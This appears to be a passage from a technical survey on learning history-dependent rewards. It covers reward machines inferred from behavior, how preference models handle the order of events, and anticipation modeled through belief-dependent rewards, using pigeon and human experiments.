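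More data may not settle which machine is right. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, study models in which the world itself responds to its history. They prove that if two models assign the same probability to everything the observed behavior can produce, the posterior odds between them always equal the prior odds. In their example, one model stores a cue and the other does not, and the difference shows only if the agent runs to the end of a corridor. An agent that always waits passes through every memory state of the first model without producing any evidence for it. The proof cancels equal likelihoods, so it also applies to a posterior over reward machines. Murjani and Patel also give a fast algorithm that takes two candidate models and either shows that the existing behavior cannot separate them or finds an action that would.

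### Deducing a machine from choices

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) replaces the random search with logical deduction. It assumes the observer knows the transition probabilities and the event label of each state, but never sees the rewards or the nodes. The agent knows which node it is in and follows the best policy for a maximum-entropy objective, which adds a bonus for varied choices.

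Since the nodes are hidden, Shehab and colleagues describe behavior with what they call a prefix tree policy. It gives the probability of each action in state $s$ after the whole sequence of labels $\sigma$ seen so far:

$$\pi_{\text{tree}}(a\mid s,\sigma)=\pi_{\text{product}}\big(a\mid s,\ \delta^{*}(n_0,\sigma)\big)$$

Here $\delta^{*}(n_0,\sigma)$ is the node that the machine reaches after reading $\sigma$. On the right side, the history affects the action only through this node. If the agent behaves differently in the same state after two histories, those histories must have led to different nodes.

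Their main example is a robot that patrols four rooms in the order A, B, C, D. If the robot reaches room B from A, it heads for C next, but if it started in B, it has not visited A yet, so it heads for A. The histories "A, B" and "B" therefore lead to different nodes. The method collects every such pair of histories up to some length.

It then turns the pairs into a satisfiability problem, which asks whether a set of true-or-false variables can meet a list of logical conditions. For each event label $k$ there is a table $B_k$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is 1 if event $k$ moves the machine from node $i$ to node $j$, and 0 otherwise. Each row must contain exactly one 1, so that every event leads somewhere definite. Let $e_1$ be the vector with a 1 for the starting node and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying it by the transposed tables for a history's events, in order, gives a vector with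 a single 1 at the node where that history ends. Every pair of histories $k_1\dots k_l$ and $k'_1\dots k'_m$ then adds the condition

$$\big(B_{k_l}^{\top}\cdots B_{k_1}^{\top}e_1\big)\wedge\big(B_{k'_m}^{\top}\cdots B_{k'_1}^{\top}e_1\big)=0$$

where $\wedge$ compares the two vectors entry by entry, and the zero on the right means that they never have a 1 in the same place.

The algorithm first tries to meet all the conditions with one node, then with two, and so on until a solver succeeds. This gives the smallest set of nodes and transitions that is consistent with the behavior. A standard IRL method then finds rewards for the transitions.

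Shehab and colleagues prove that a machine that fits every history up to length $|S|\,n_{\max}^2$ also fits all longer ones, where $n_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the number of nodes. If the true machine and the learned one run side by side in the same world, there are at most $|S|\,n_{\max}^2$ combinations of world state, true node and learned node. A longer history must repeat a combination, and removing the steps between the two occurrences leaves the end point unchanged, so any contradiction in a long history also appears in a short one.

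With 16 world states and four nodes, this length is 256 for the patrol task, but in practice histories of up to six events were enough. The solver found six machines that differed only in the names of their nodes. With an optional rule that treats several steps in the same room as one visit, this took 0.8 seconds and 7,264 pairs of histories. Without the rule, there were 168,341 pairs. The rule suits patrolling but not savoring, because three evenings of looking forward to a bottle of champagne are not the same as one.

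### Machines that behavior cannot tell apart

The guarantee holds only up to policy equivalence, meaning that the learned machine produces the same behavior as the true one in the given environment but may otherwise be very different. In another example from Shehab and colleagues, a robot stacks blocks in a certain order to earn a reward of 1 forever after. If it passes through a forbidden arrangement on the way, it gets 0.2 once and then nothing. After either outcome, its actions no longer affect its reward, so it acts at random, and lasting success looks the same to an observer as permanent failure. With a limit of four nodes, more than 1,000 machines fitted the behavior, and with a limit of three, the algorithm found a machine smaller than the true one.

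The dinner plans have the same problem. Suppose a person behaves as the dinner machine prescribes, and the state records what is already booked for the third weekend. The person has the French dinner second if the third dinner is at home, and first if it is lobster. No choices remain after the first weekend, so no two histories lead to different behavior in the same state. The algorithm therefore needs only one node.

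If the event labels include the booking, a one-node machine can explain the choices. It gives a French dinner a reward of −1 when no lobster is booked and +1 when lobster is booked, with a discount factor of 0.9. A person with these rewards puts off the French dinner in the first case and has it early in the second, as observed. But the machine implies that, when no lobster will follow, the person dislikes French dinners and would skip them if they could.

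Letting the person choose the third dinner on the day would help. In the hand-built machine, lobster is worth 2.4 more than home after "French, home" and 2.0 more after "home, French". With a rationality coefficient of 1, the person picks lobster 92 percent of the time in the first case and 88 percent in the second, so the two histories must lead to different nodes. An observer would need to see about 1,100 choices after each history to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level.

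### Applying the method to people

Nobody can watch one person plan the same three weekends 2,200 times. Pooling data from many people would provide enough observations, but if their preferences differ, the resulting machine may describe none of them. The prefix tree policy also consists of exact probabilities, while real data give only estimates. As Murjani and Patel point out for their own models, two estimates of the same distribution almost always differ slightly. If a learner treated every such difference as real, nearly every history would get its own node, so the learner needs a tolerance below which it ignores differences.

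The first version of the method used only simulated agents and exact policies. The journal version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), extends the results to a finite set of demonstrations and adds tests on a robot arm and on real data from experiments with mice. It still assumes that the demonstrator follows an optimal policy, so if a person keeps postponing a planned treat against their own intentions, the algorithm would have to encode this inconsistency in the reward machine as though it were a goal.

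Someone must also supply the event labels. A label such as "ate at a French restaurant" is easy to define, but if what matters to the person is that the dinner was a reunion with a friend, no machine built on restaurant labels can represent that preference. Two other methods learn the labels along with the machine. *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) extracts the key events and the machine from visual demonstrations of robot tasks. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) learns both in grid worlds without being given any labels, and recovers the patrol machine and the layout of the rooms.

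Learning the labels makes the problem much larger. With histories of up to nine steps, the patrol task produced 414 million pairs, or about 25 gigabytes of data. Shehab and colleagues therefore also tried starting with short histories and asking only about the longer pairs on which the remaining candidate machines were most evenly split. This reduced the number of pairs to 292,000 and roughly halved the running time. Such questions might suit people, since Lazzati and Metelli's participants were able to say what they would do after histories they had not lived through, though the answers would be hypothetical, like most of the evidence on savoring.

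Savoring and habit are harder to fit into a reward machine because they change by degrees. Reward machines were designed for tasks with stages, and each node "encodes how far the agent has advanced toward the goal" (*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, 2026). Suppose a person's habit level moves halfway toward current consumption each week, and consumption is either 0 or 1. After ten weeks the level can take 1,024 different values, one for each possible history. Rounding it to the nearest hundredth every week keeps the error below about 0.01 and needs only 101 nodes, which is manageable if a designer builds the machine by hand. But if the machine has to be inferred, the length of history that guarantees a correct result grows with the square of the number of nodes, and would be 20,402 weeks even in a world with two states.

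Random variation in how much people enjoy things also makes a reward machine harder to learn. Corazza and colleagues note that when rewards are noisy, methods that look for an exact match find either no consistent machine or an enormous one that has fitted the noise. Their method outputs a probability distribution at each transition instead of a fixed reward. It works if the learner observes the rewards and knows how large the noise can be, but an observer who sees only choices doesn't have this information.

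A reward machine also reads only events that have happened. In the earlier surprise party example, a label for "heard about the party" would distinguish the person who knows from the one who does not. But how much someone looks forward to a party also depends on how sure they are that it will take place, and their certainty can change without any event that an observer would think to label.

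## Learning from human comparisons of trajectories

Comparisons can give more direct evidence of people's preferences about order than everyday behavior does, because an experimenter can show someone the same events in two different orders and ask which is better. Whether a reward model can learn anything from the answer depends on how it turns a trajectory into a score.

### Two orders, one score

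In the survey about the abrasive aunt, 90 percent of visitors wanted to see her this weekend and their friends the next, not the other way round. Let $a$ be the reward that a model gives to a weekend with the aunt, and $f$ the reward for a weekend with the friends. If the model adds up rewards without discounting, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of preferring the aunt first as

$$P=\frac{e^{a+f}}{e^{a+f}+e^{f+a}}=\frac{1}{2}$$

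whatever $a$ and $f$ are. To predict 90 percent, the two scores would have to differ by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, but they always differ by zero. Raising the rationality coefficient only multiplies that zero.

Collecting more answers would leave $a$ and $f$ at their initial values. Training changes $a$ in proportion to the prediction error times the difference in how many aunt weekends the two trajectories contain. That difference is zero because both trajectories contain one.

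The tie is exact only if the model's input for each weekend is the same in either position. Including the date in the state would break the tie. In simulated robot tasks, the tie is often broken unintentionally, because a robot that turns and then walks passes through different states from one that walks and then turns.

Discounting breaks the tie in the wrong direction. With a discount factor of 0.9 per weekend, the aunt-first score exceeds the other by $0.1(a-f)$. To predict that 90 percent of answers favor seeing the aunt first, the model has to value the aunt's weekend 22 more than the friends'. It would then predict that someone with time for only one visit chooses the aunt, at odds of about 3.5 billion to one. Suppose the data also include an equal number of questions about a single visit, and 90 percent of those answers favor the friends. The best fit then predicts that 86 percent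 choose the friends for a single visit, which is close to the data, but that only 46 percent choose to see the aunt first.

Most methods for preference-based reinforcement learning still closely follow the summed-reward framework of Christiano and colleagues, according to Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. These methods add only ways to collect fewer comparisons or to train the policy better. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) scores each clip by its discounted sum of rewards. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, with a discount factor of 0.9 and 350 human-labeled comparisons of a vehicle driving off-road.

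Some models that appear to process a trajectory as a whole also ignore the order of its steps. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) transfers preferences from one robot task to another using a network that summarizes each clip as a list of numbers. The network processes each step separately and then averages the results, so the order of the steps doesn't affect the summary.

Reward models for chatbots mostly avoid the problem. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) that most of this training treats a response as a single step, so there are no rewards to add up across steps. The problem would return if a developer scored a long conversation by summing separate scores for its turns.

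### Features of the whole trajectory

One alternative is to measure features of the trajectory as a whole and learn a weight for each. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, use the form

$$R(\tau)=w\cdot\Phi(\tau)$$

where $\Phi(\tau)$ lists features such as path length and the terrain a delivery robot has crossed, and $w$ lists their weights. The program keeps a probability distribution over $w$ and asks about the pair of trajectories whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. But each feature in $\Phi$ is itself a discounted sum over steps, which makes the total a discounted sum as well.

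Features that depend on order would remove this limit. Loewenstein and Prelec's model already has such features, since its improvement and unevenness terms describe the whole sequence, with $\beta$ and $\sigma$ as their weights. For the two visits, one feature that equals 1 when the better visit comes last and −1 otherwise is enough. A weight of 1.1 on it produces the observed 90 percent.

Someone has to think of the feature first, and a program that chooses its own questions will not reveal that the feature is missing. If the model uses an undiscounted sum, every possible $w$ predicts a tie between the two orders. The program therefore calculates that comparing them would provide no information, and never selects that comparison.

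### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people who compare clips judge the quality of the decisions in them, not the rewards collected. Their measure is regret, the amount by which the actions in a clip lower the best return still achievable:

$$\text{regret}(\tau)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

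$V^*$ is the value of a state and $Q^*$ is the value of taking an action in a state, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. The regret model replaces the summed reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with negative regret.

Suppose an agent loses a point at every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two good moves, and another shows two bad ones, each setting the agent back by two points. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the summed model predicts a tie. The clips' regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model gives the good moves a 98 percent chance of being preferred. Knox and colleagues collected human comparisons in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than the sum did. They also prove that unlimited comparisons generated by regret determine a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. The summed model lacks this guarantee in several situations,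 for example when clips are one step long.

The regret model accounts for what happens after a clip ends. Suppose the visit with the aunt is worth −1 and the one with friends is worth 1, both are certain to happen, and raters see only the first weekend. The summed model predicts that 88 percent prefer the clip with the friends. The regret model adds the value of the next weekend's visit to each clip, so both clips total 0 and it predicts a tie. But it counts only the value of the coming visit itself, not of looking forward to it or dreading it. Knox and colleagues also note that regret reduces to the plain sum when two trajectories start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance, so for complete trajectories the two orders of visits again tie at 50 percent.

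A wrong assumption about how people judge trajectories also changes what the learned values mean. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where raters judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward. The learner then recovers the negative regret for each step and treats it as the reward.

### Models with memory

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, kept the sum but let each reward depend on a hidden state $h$, which the model updates at every step:

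$$G(\tau)=\sum_t R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}),\qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t)$$

Both $R$ and the update rule $\delta$ are parts of a recurrent neural network, which carries numbers forward from one step to the next. Training provides one total score per trajectory, and the network must infer each step's contribution from it. Statisticians call this multiple-instance learning, because each label applies to a bag of items rather than a single item. In the aunt example, $h$ could record that the aunt's visit is over, and the friends' visit could earn 2.2 more after the aunt's visit than before it. The model would then predict 90 percent.

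In one test, an agent had to collect a key before entering a treasure zone, and the reward model's only input was the agent's position. The mean squared error in predicting the total score was 7.76 for a model without memory and 0.39 for the recurrent network that did best across tasks. Early and colleagues also swapped some of the labels. On nearly every measure in the simpler tasks, this network outperformed a memoryless model trained on correct labels until at least 30 percent of its own labels were swapped. A program supplied all the original labels, so these results show that the method can recover a history-dependent rule, but not that people follow one.

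The following year, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and added weights:

$$\text{score}(\tau)=\sum_t w_t(\tau)\,\hat r(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_t,a_t)$$

The reward at each step can depend on everything so far, and the weight $w_t$ can also depend on what comes later. In principle this can represent a preference for spreading.

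Some of what such a model learns can be lost when it is used to train an agent, because Kim and colleagues keep the step rewards $\hat r$ and drop the weights. Suppose the model fit the aunt data with rewards of −2.2 and 2.2, and weights of 0.25 on the first weekend and 0.75 on the second. Its scores for the two orders would differ by 2.2, as they should, but an agent that added up the rewards without the weights would be indifferent between them.

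Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (*PAWS*, 2026) identify a general form of this mismatch, in which a model is trained on whole segments but the agent learns from its estimates for single steps. Their method instead updates the policy using a measure of how good each whole segment is, and it outperformed earlier methods on simulated robots. Using whole segments could preserve preferences about the order of events within a segment, but not across segments.

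### An experiment with human and scripted labels

Kim and colleagues tested whether memory helps with real human judgments. They used existing recordings of a four-legged robot in a maze, two walking or hopping robots, and a robot arm. For each task, the researchers themselves watched 100 to 1,000 pairs of three-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. They fitted three reward models to the same labels, trained an agent on each model eight times, and measured performance by the benchmark's own standard. They then repeated the experiment with a script that always chose the clip with the higher total benchmark reward.

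| Tasks | Source of labels | Sum of Markov rewards | Recurrent network | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | People | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.3 |
| Maze | Script | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Walking and hopping | People | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Walking and hopping | Script | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Robot arm | People | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |
| Robot arm | Script | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |

(For the robot arm, the numbers are success rates in percent. For the others, 0 is random behavior and 100 is an expert's score.)

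In the maze, the transformer scored more than twice as high as the Markov model with human labels and nearly twice as high with scripted labels, which follow a plain sum exactly. Much of its advantage there must therefore come from something other than history-dependent judgments. Kim and colleagues suggest that using past information gives the agent a reward that is easier to learn from.

On the four walking and hopping tasks, the transformer leads the Markov model by 21 points with human labels and by almost none with scripted ones. This looks like better evidence, but most of the 21-point lead comes from one task, where the Markov model averaged 11.6 with a standard deviation of 30. Without that task, the Markov model averages 79.4 and the transformer 83.5.

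The human labels also differed from the scripted ones for reasons unrelated to order. Raters had instructions to mark down a robot that had fallen over or was facing away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the other robot, but the benchmark's rewards did not include this penalty. The clips were random excerpts, so the study did not test whether people prefer one order of the same events to another.

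A separate demonstration shows more clearly why memory matters. Kim and colleagues trained a one-legged robot to do double backflips using 300 human comparisons. An agent with a Markov reward failed to learn them because the reward has to depend on how many times the robot has already turned over.

### Comparisons made by an automaton

Where the right order is known in advance, a program can make the comparisons. Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, use a finite automaton, which resembles a reward machine but outputs no rewards. It tracks how many subgoals a trajectory has completed in the required order. The program then scores the trajectory as

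$$\text{score}(\tau)=w_s N_s(\tau)-w_d\, d(\tau)$$

where $N_s$ is the number of subgoals completed in order, $d$ is the distance to the next one, and $w_s$ is much larger than $w_d$. The program uses these scores only to rank pairs of trajectories. It then learns a reward from the rankings, with the automaton's current state included in the state of the world.

If an automaton requires visiting the aunt and then the friends, the preferred order completes two subgoals and the reverse order completes one. The learned reward can therefore depend on the order without anyone choosing numerical rewards by hand. This method suits tasks such as robotic assembly, where the steps have a correct sequence. It cannot show what people prefer, because the designer has already specified the order in the automaton. The preferences of the 10 percent of visitors who wanted to see their friends first would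 not affect the result.

### What a rater's judgment contains

Human comparisons contain information about what people prefer, but splitting trajectories into clips can remove preferences about order and anticipation. If an experimenter cuts two weekends into separate clips, raters compare a visit to the aunt with a visit to friends, and they choose the friends. No clip contains both visits, so even the most flexible model can't learn from these answers which order people prefer. Savoring is even harder to capture, because a three-second clip of someone opening the champagne leaves out the days they spent looking forward to it.

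Longer clips would help. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) ask for comparisons of full trajectories instead of short segments, partly because models of human judgment on segments may be wrong. But in their experiments a program generates the preferences from a discounted sum, so the labels contain no anticipation either.

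Even a rater who watches a video of the whole week does not feel what the person in it feels. When the person glances at a bottle of champagne on Thursday, the rater has to guess whether they are enjoying the thought of Saturday. The rater may also know how the week ends, which the person did not know on Thursday. A rater with no stake in the champagne might reasonably judge only whether the person got to drink it. Kim and colleagues asked the raters in their experiment which clip was more helpful for achieving the robot's objective, so the raters had no reason to consider how any moment felt.

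People who rate their own experiences avoid this problem, but they rate from memory. Early and colleagues cite psychological research on the peak-end rule, which says that people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its last one. Their example is a travel program that learns from customers' star ratings. Suppose one holiday has five days worth 6 each, and another has days worth 3, 3, 3, 9 and 8. The first has the higher total, 30 against 26, but customers who rate by the average of the peak and the end would give it 6 and the second 8.5.

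A preference for improvement can produce the same ranking. In Loewenstein and Prelec's model, with a weight of 0.3 on improvement and none on spreading, the first holiday is worth 30 and the second 30.8. A customer with these preferences would choose the second holiday in advance, knowing exactly what each day would be like, so the travel program is right to save the best days for last. But if a customer wants the most enjoyment and merely remembers the end best, the program gives up four points of that customer's enjoyment to get a better review. Early and colleagues ask whether an agent should maximize a reward that includes such a bias, but leave the question open.

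Raters' judgments also depend on how well they expect the agent to perform. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who thinks the trained car will drive perfectly should prefer the short road, while someone who expects mistakes should prefer the long one, even if both want the same thing. In a study with human raters, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. A rater's choice can therefore reflect a forecast of what happens after the clip, and a reward model that does not represent this forecast will attribute the choice to something in the clip.

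Raters' answers also depend on how an experimenter asks for them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make these answers fit either the summed model or the regret model. Showing people the quantities a model uses, or training them to follow that model, brought their answers close to it. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects in some cases. The aim was to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves, which makes sense if those preferences come from a Markov reward. But if someone cares about the order of events, training them to add up the rewards of individual moments would remove that preference from the data, and the summed model would appear to fit well.

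A model with memory can fit labels that mix all these influences. As Early and colleagues observe, the mathematics is the same whether the hidden state describes something in the rater's mind or something in the world that only the rater can see. A number that rises toward the end of a holiday could stand for growing anticipation, a taste for improvement or the greater weight of recent memories. All three can produce the same labels, so predicting the labels more accurately does not show which explanation is right.

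Asking raters for their reasons might separate some of these cases. Nayak and colleagues had annotators tick reasons such as safe clearance or a shorter path, and trained their model to predict the reasons along with the choices. A list for holidays could include "gave me something to look forward to" and "ended well". But the part of their model that predicts reasons averages over the steps of a clip, so it would predict the same reasons whatever order the days came in.

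## Adding beliefs to the state: anticipation as reward

Reward machines and networks with memory record what has happened, but savoring and dread depend on what a person expects to happen. For an event certain to happen on a fixed date, adding a countdown to the state is enough. For an uncertain event, the state has to include the person's beliefs. The hardest case is an event that depends on the person's later choices, because the pleasure of looking forward to it then depends on their plan.

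### A countdown to a fixed date

Suppose a friend is coming in seven days to share the champagne, and nobody can change the date. Let the state include $k$, the number of days left at the start of each day. Adding up Loewenstein's savoring over one day gives a reward for that day of waiting:

$$w_k=\frac{a\left(e^{\,d-r}-1\right)}{d-r}\,e^{-dk}$$

Here $r$ is the discount rate, $d$ sets how fast anticipation fades with distance in time, $a$ is vividness, and the champagne itself is worth 1. The value of the plan with $k$ days left is then

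$$V_k=w_k+e^{-r}\,V_{k-1},\qquad V_0=1$$

With the rates from the earlier example ($r=0.01$, $d=0.3$, $a=0.1$), the reward is 0.014 for the first day of waiting and 0.086 for the last. Discounted to the start, the seven days of waiting are worth 0.28 and the champagne is worth 0.93. The total is 1.21, the same as in Loewenstein's model.

Each reward depends only on the current state, so this is an ordinary MDP and standard algorithms can solve it. It also assigns the pleasure to the days when the person feels it. If the friend unexpectedly cancels with two days to go, the person has still enjoyed five days of savoring, worth 0.14. A dental appointment works the same way with the signs reversed. Two separate events need two countdowns.

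Simpler versions need less in the state. In the lecture slides *Utility from Anticipation*, Bushong (2025) assumes that people savor only what will happen in the next period. If savoring adds a fraction $\varphi$ of the event's value and each period of delay multiplies value by $\delta$, a kiss is worth 1 now, $\varphi+\delta$ in the next period, and $\delta(\varphi+\delta)$ in the one after. The person waits exactly one period if $\varphi+\delta$ is more than 1.

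Tannira and Bettencourt instead make every moment of waiting equally pleasant or unpleasant, so the state only has to record that the event is coming. If waiting adds a fraction $\kappa$ of the event's value per unit of time and the discount rate is $r$, an event after a delay $T$ counts for

$$e^{-rT}+\frac{\kappa}{r}\left(1-e^{-rT}\right)$$

of its full value. With a discount rate of 5 percent and a dread rate of 2.5 percent, a loss never counts for less than half its size, however distant it is. With a savoring rate of 7.5 percent, a pleasure's value climbs toward 1.5 and a later date is always better. Without a countdown, this model cannot reproduce Loewenstein's curve, in which value rises and then falls.

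### Beliefs about an uncertain event

Suppose a person thinks there is an even chance that friends are planning a party for Saturday. A countdown can record how far off Saturday is, but the person's pleasure on Thursday also depends on how likely the party seems.

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes an agent that cannot see the whole state. The agent keeps a belief state $b$, which gives the probability of each possible state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after taking action $a$ and seeing observation $o$:

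$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s p(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}$$

$O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of the observation if the new state is $s'$. For example, suppose friends who are planning a party ask the person about their favorite cake 60 percent of the time, and friends who are not planning one ask 10 percent of the time. If a friend asks, the probability of a party rises from 50 to 86 percent.

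In a standard POMDP, reward still depends on the true state, and the agent averages it over its beliefs:

$$\rho(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a)$$

*A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, 2010) drops this equation and lets $\rho(b,a)$ be a reward for the belief itself. Its motivating applications are surveillance and exploration, where the goal is to know something. A searcher who has checked every other place can know where a hidden object is without having seen it, but a reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot reflect this knowledge. Recording the whole search in the state would work, but it would create a huge number of states. The belief state instead summarizes the search in one probability distribution.

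A finite set of states still allows infinitely many beliefs, so planning is harder than in an ordinary MDP. Araya-López and colleagues prove that if $\rho$ is convex in beliefs, so is the value function, which lets existing POMDP algorithms work with limited changes. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) later adapted tree search, which plans by simulating possible futures, to belief-dependent rewards.

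A person with a convex reward likes early news or is indifferent to it. The table compares a person who stays at 50 percent until Saturday with one who finds out on Monday, for three ways savoring might depend on the probability $p$.

| Savoring at probability $p$ | Stays at 50 percent | Finds out on Monday (average) | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
| $p^2$ (convex) | 0.25 | 0.50 | To know |
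| $\sqrt{p}$ (concave) | 0.71 | 0.50 | Not to know |

A reward that is convex in beliefs suits a surveillance robot, but a person who enjoys living in hope has a concave reward. Dread lowers reward, so the curvature reverses. Someone who feels more than a hundredth of full dread at a one percent chance of bad news has a convex reward and should want the test result early.

When savoring is proportional to probability and beliefs are accurate, a person chooses as if they received a fixed reward on each day when a party was really coming. We therefore cannot tell from their choices that beliefs matter, even though a person who has heard about the party is happier on Thursday than one who has not.

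### Surprise and anticipation

People and animals often want early news even when they can't act on it, whereas proportional savoring implies indifference to it. In *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*, Iigaya, Story and colleagues (2016) propose that surprise makes anticipation stronger.

Their model begins with a cue which announces that a reward $R$ will arrive after a delay $T$. In Loewenstein's notation, the cue's value is

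$$Q=\eta A+B,\qquad A=\frac{R\left(e^{-rT}-e^{-dT}\right)}{d-r},\qquad B=R\,e^{-rT}$$

where $\eta A$ is the value of anticipation and $B$ is the value of the reward itself. This is Loewenstein's formula with $\eta$ in place of $a$. Iigaya and colleagues then let $\eta$ grow with surprise:

$$\eta=\eta_0+c\,|\delta|$$

The reward prediction error $\delta$ is the value of the cue minus the value the agent expected just before seeing it. The model uses its absolute size, so bad news strengthens dread just as good news strengthens savoring. The boost lasts for the whole wait.

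The definition is circular, because $\delta$ depends on $Q$ and $Q$ depends on $\delta$. Suppose the good cue appears with probability $q$, and otherwise nothing is coming. The agent then expects $qQ$ beforehand, so $\delta=(1-q)Q$, and solving for $Q$ gives

$$Q=\frac{\eta_0A+B}{1-(1-q)\,cA}$$

If $(1-q)cA$ reaches 1, value has no finite solution, because surprise and value raise each other without limit. Iigaya and colleagues note that a boost that levels off avoids this and leads to similar predictions.

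To compute this reward, the state has to include the size of the surprise as well as the current belief. Two pigeons may both be certain that food will come in 30 seconds, but if one has just found out and the other knew all along, the model assigns more pleasure to the first one while it waits.

### Pigeons that prefer a gamble to a certainty

Iigaya and colleagues developed the model partly to explain a 1990 experiment by Spetch and colleagues. Pigeons chose between two colored targets. One always led to food after a delay. The other led half the time to a cue that meant food after the same delay, and half the time to a cue that meant no food. At short delays the birds tended to prefer the certain food, but as the delay grew, they shifted toward the target that gave them half as much food. Some also pecked enthusiastically after the cue that meant food, while birds that had chosen the certain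 food waited quietly.

In the model, guaranteed food involves no surprise and is worth $\eta_0A+B$. With $q=\tfrac12$, the gamble is worth half the value of its good cue, so the pigeon prefers it when $cA$ is between 1 and 2. The table uses illustrative settings from Iigaya and colleagues ($R=1$, $d=r/2$, $\eta_0=c=3r$), with $r$ set at 4 percent per second.

| Delay | Certain food | Gamble without the boost | Gamble with the boost |
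|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 seconds | 1.34 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 35 seconds | 1.75 | 0.87 | 3.49 |
| 100 seconds | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

With these settings, the gamble is better at delays between about 12 and 78 seconds. The return to guaranteed food at very long delays is a new prediction. The 1990 experiment had only four birds, which differed greatly from one another, and one of them seemed to show this second reversal.

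Later experiments found that pigeons also choose a 50 percent chance of food with a clear signal over a 75 percent chance without one, and a 20 percent chance with a signal over a 50 percent chance without one. Smith, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons*, reduced the frequency of the good signal from 50 to 25 and then 12.5 percent, while the alternative always gave a 50 percent chance of food. The birds still strongly preferred the option with the clear signal. Smith and colleagues think that pigeons respond to how good a signal is and largely ignore how often it appears. The boosting model can reproduce this result too, but its simple linear form needs $cA$ to be between 0.86 and 1.14.

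The effect may not extend to other animals. Rats that chose between similar options in a foraging-like task preferred the one with more food, according to *Rats’ performance in a suboptimal choice procedure implemented in a natural-foraging analogue*.

### Experiments with people

Iigaya and colleagues then tested whether people want early news more when they have longer to wait. In the first experiment, 14 heterosexual men repeatedly chose between finding out at once whether a reward was coming and waiting without knowing. The rewards were erotic pictures, which participants could enjoy as soon as they appeared, unlike money. Both options led to a picture half the time, so choosing early news did not change the chance of seeing one.

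On average, the men were indifferent to knowing early when the wait was 2.5 or 7.5 seconds, but they clearly preferred to know when it was 20 or 40 seconds. In a second experiment, 31 new participants faced delays in random order and were told the delay and the odds before each choice. They showed no significant preference at 1, 5 or 10 seconds and a significant preference for early news at 20 and 40.

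The boosted model fitted the first experiment's choices better than ordinary reward learning did. The anticipation model without the boost fitted worst, because it predicts indifference at every delay and has extra parameters. The fitted value of "no picture" was negative and about as large as the positive value of a picture, so early news could bring either strong savoring or strong dread. In the fitted model, dread roughly cancels savoring at short delays, and savoring dominates at longer ones.

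These experiments involved only men, one kind of reward and waits of less than a minute. They also did not test the most striking prediction, that people would give up rewards to get news early. In a control group of 11, the wait jumped straight from 2.5 to 40 seconds. These men found the long wait particularly unpleasant, and their choices changed by a different amount, so what people are used to may also matter.

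In a follow-up study, *The value of what's to come*, Iigaya, Hauser and colleagues (2020) looked for the parts of the model in the brain. They scanned 39 people during a similar task in which the chance of a reward varied from 5 to 95 percent. The preference for early news again grew with the delay, but the chance of a reward had no consistent effect on it across participants. During the wait, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in valuing options, followed the model's anticipation signal more closely than it followed the expected value of the reward. The dopamine-producing midbrain responded to the prediction error when the cue appeared. Sustained activity in the hippocampus, which supports memory and imagining the future, linked the two regions.

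These correlations support the model's mathematical form but do not show that people enjoyed the wait. Iigaya and colleagues state that their model is neutral about the psychological source of anticipatory utility.

### Do people value information for itself?

Another explanation is that people and animals like information in the way they like food. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka proposed this after finding that monkeys chose targets that let them learn early how much water they would get, and that some of the monkeys' neurons responded to receiving more or less information than expected. Iigaya and colleagues reproduce both findings using only reward prediction errors, with boosted anticipation included in the predicted value.

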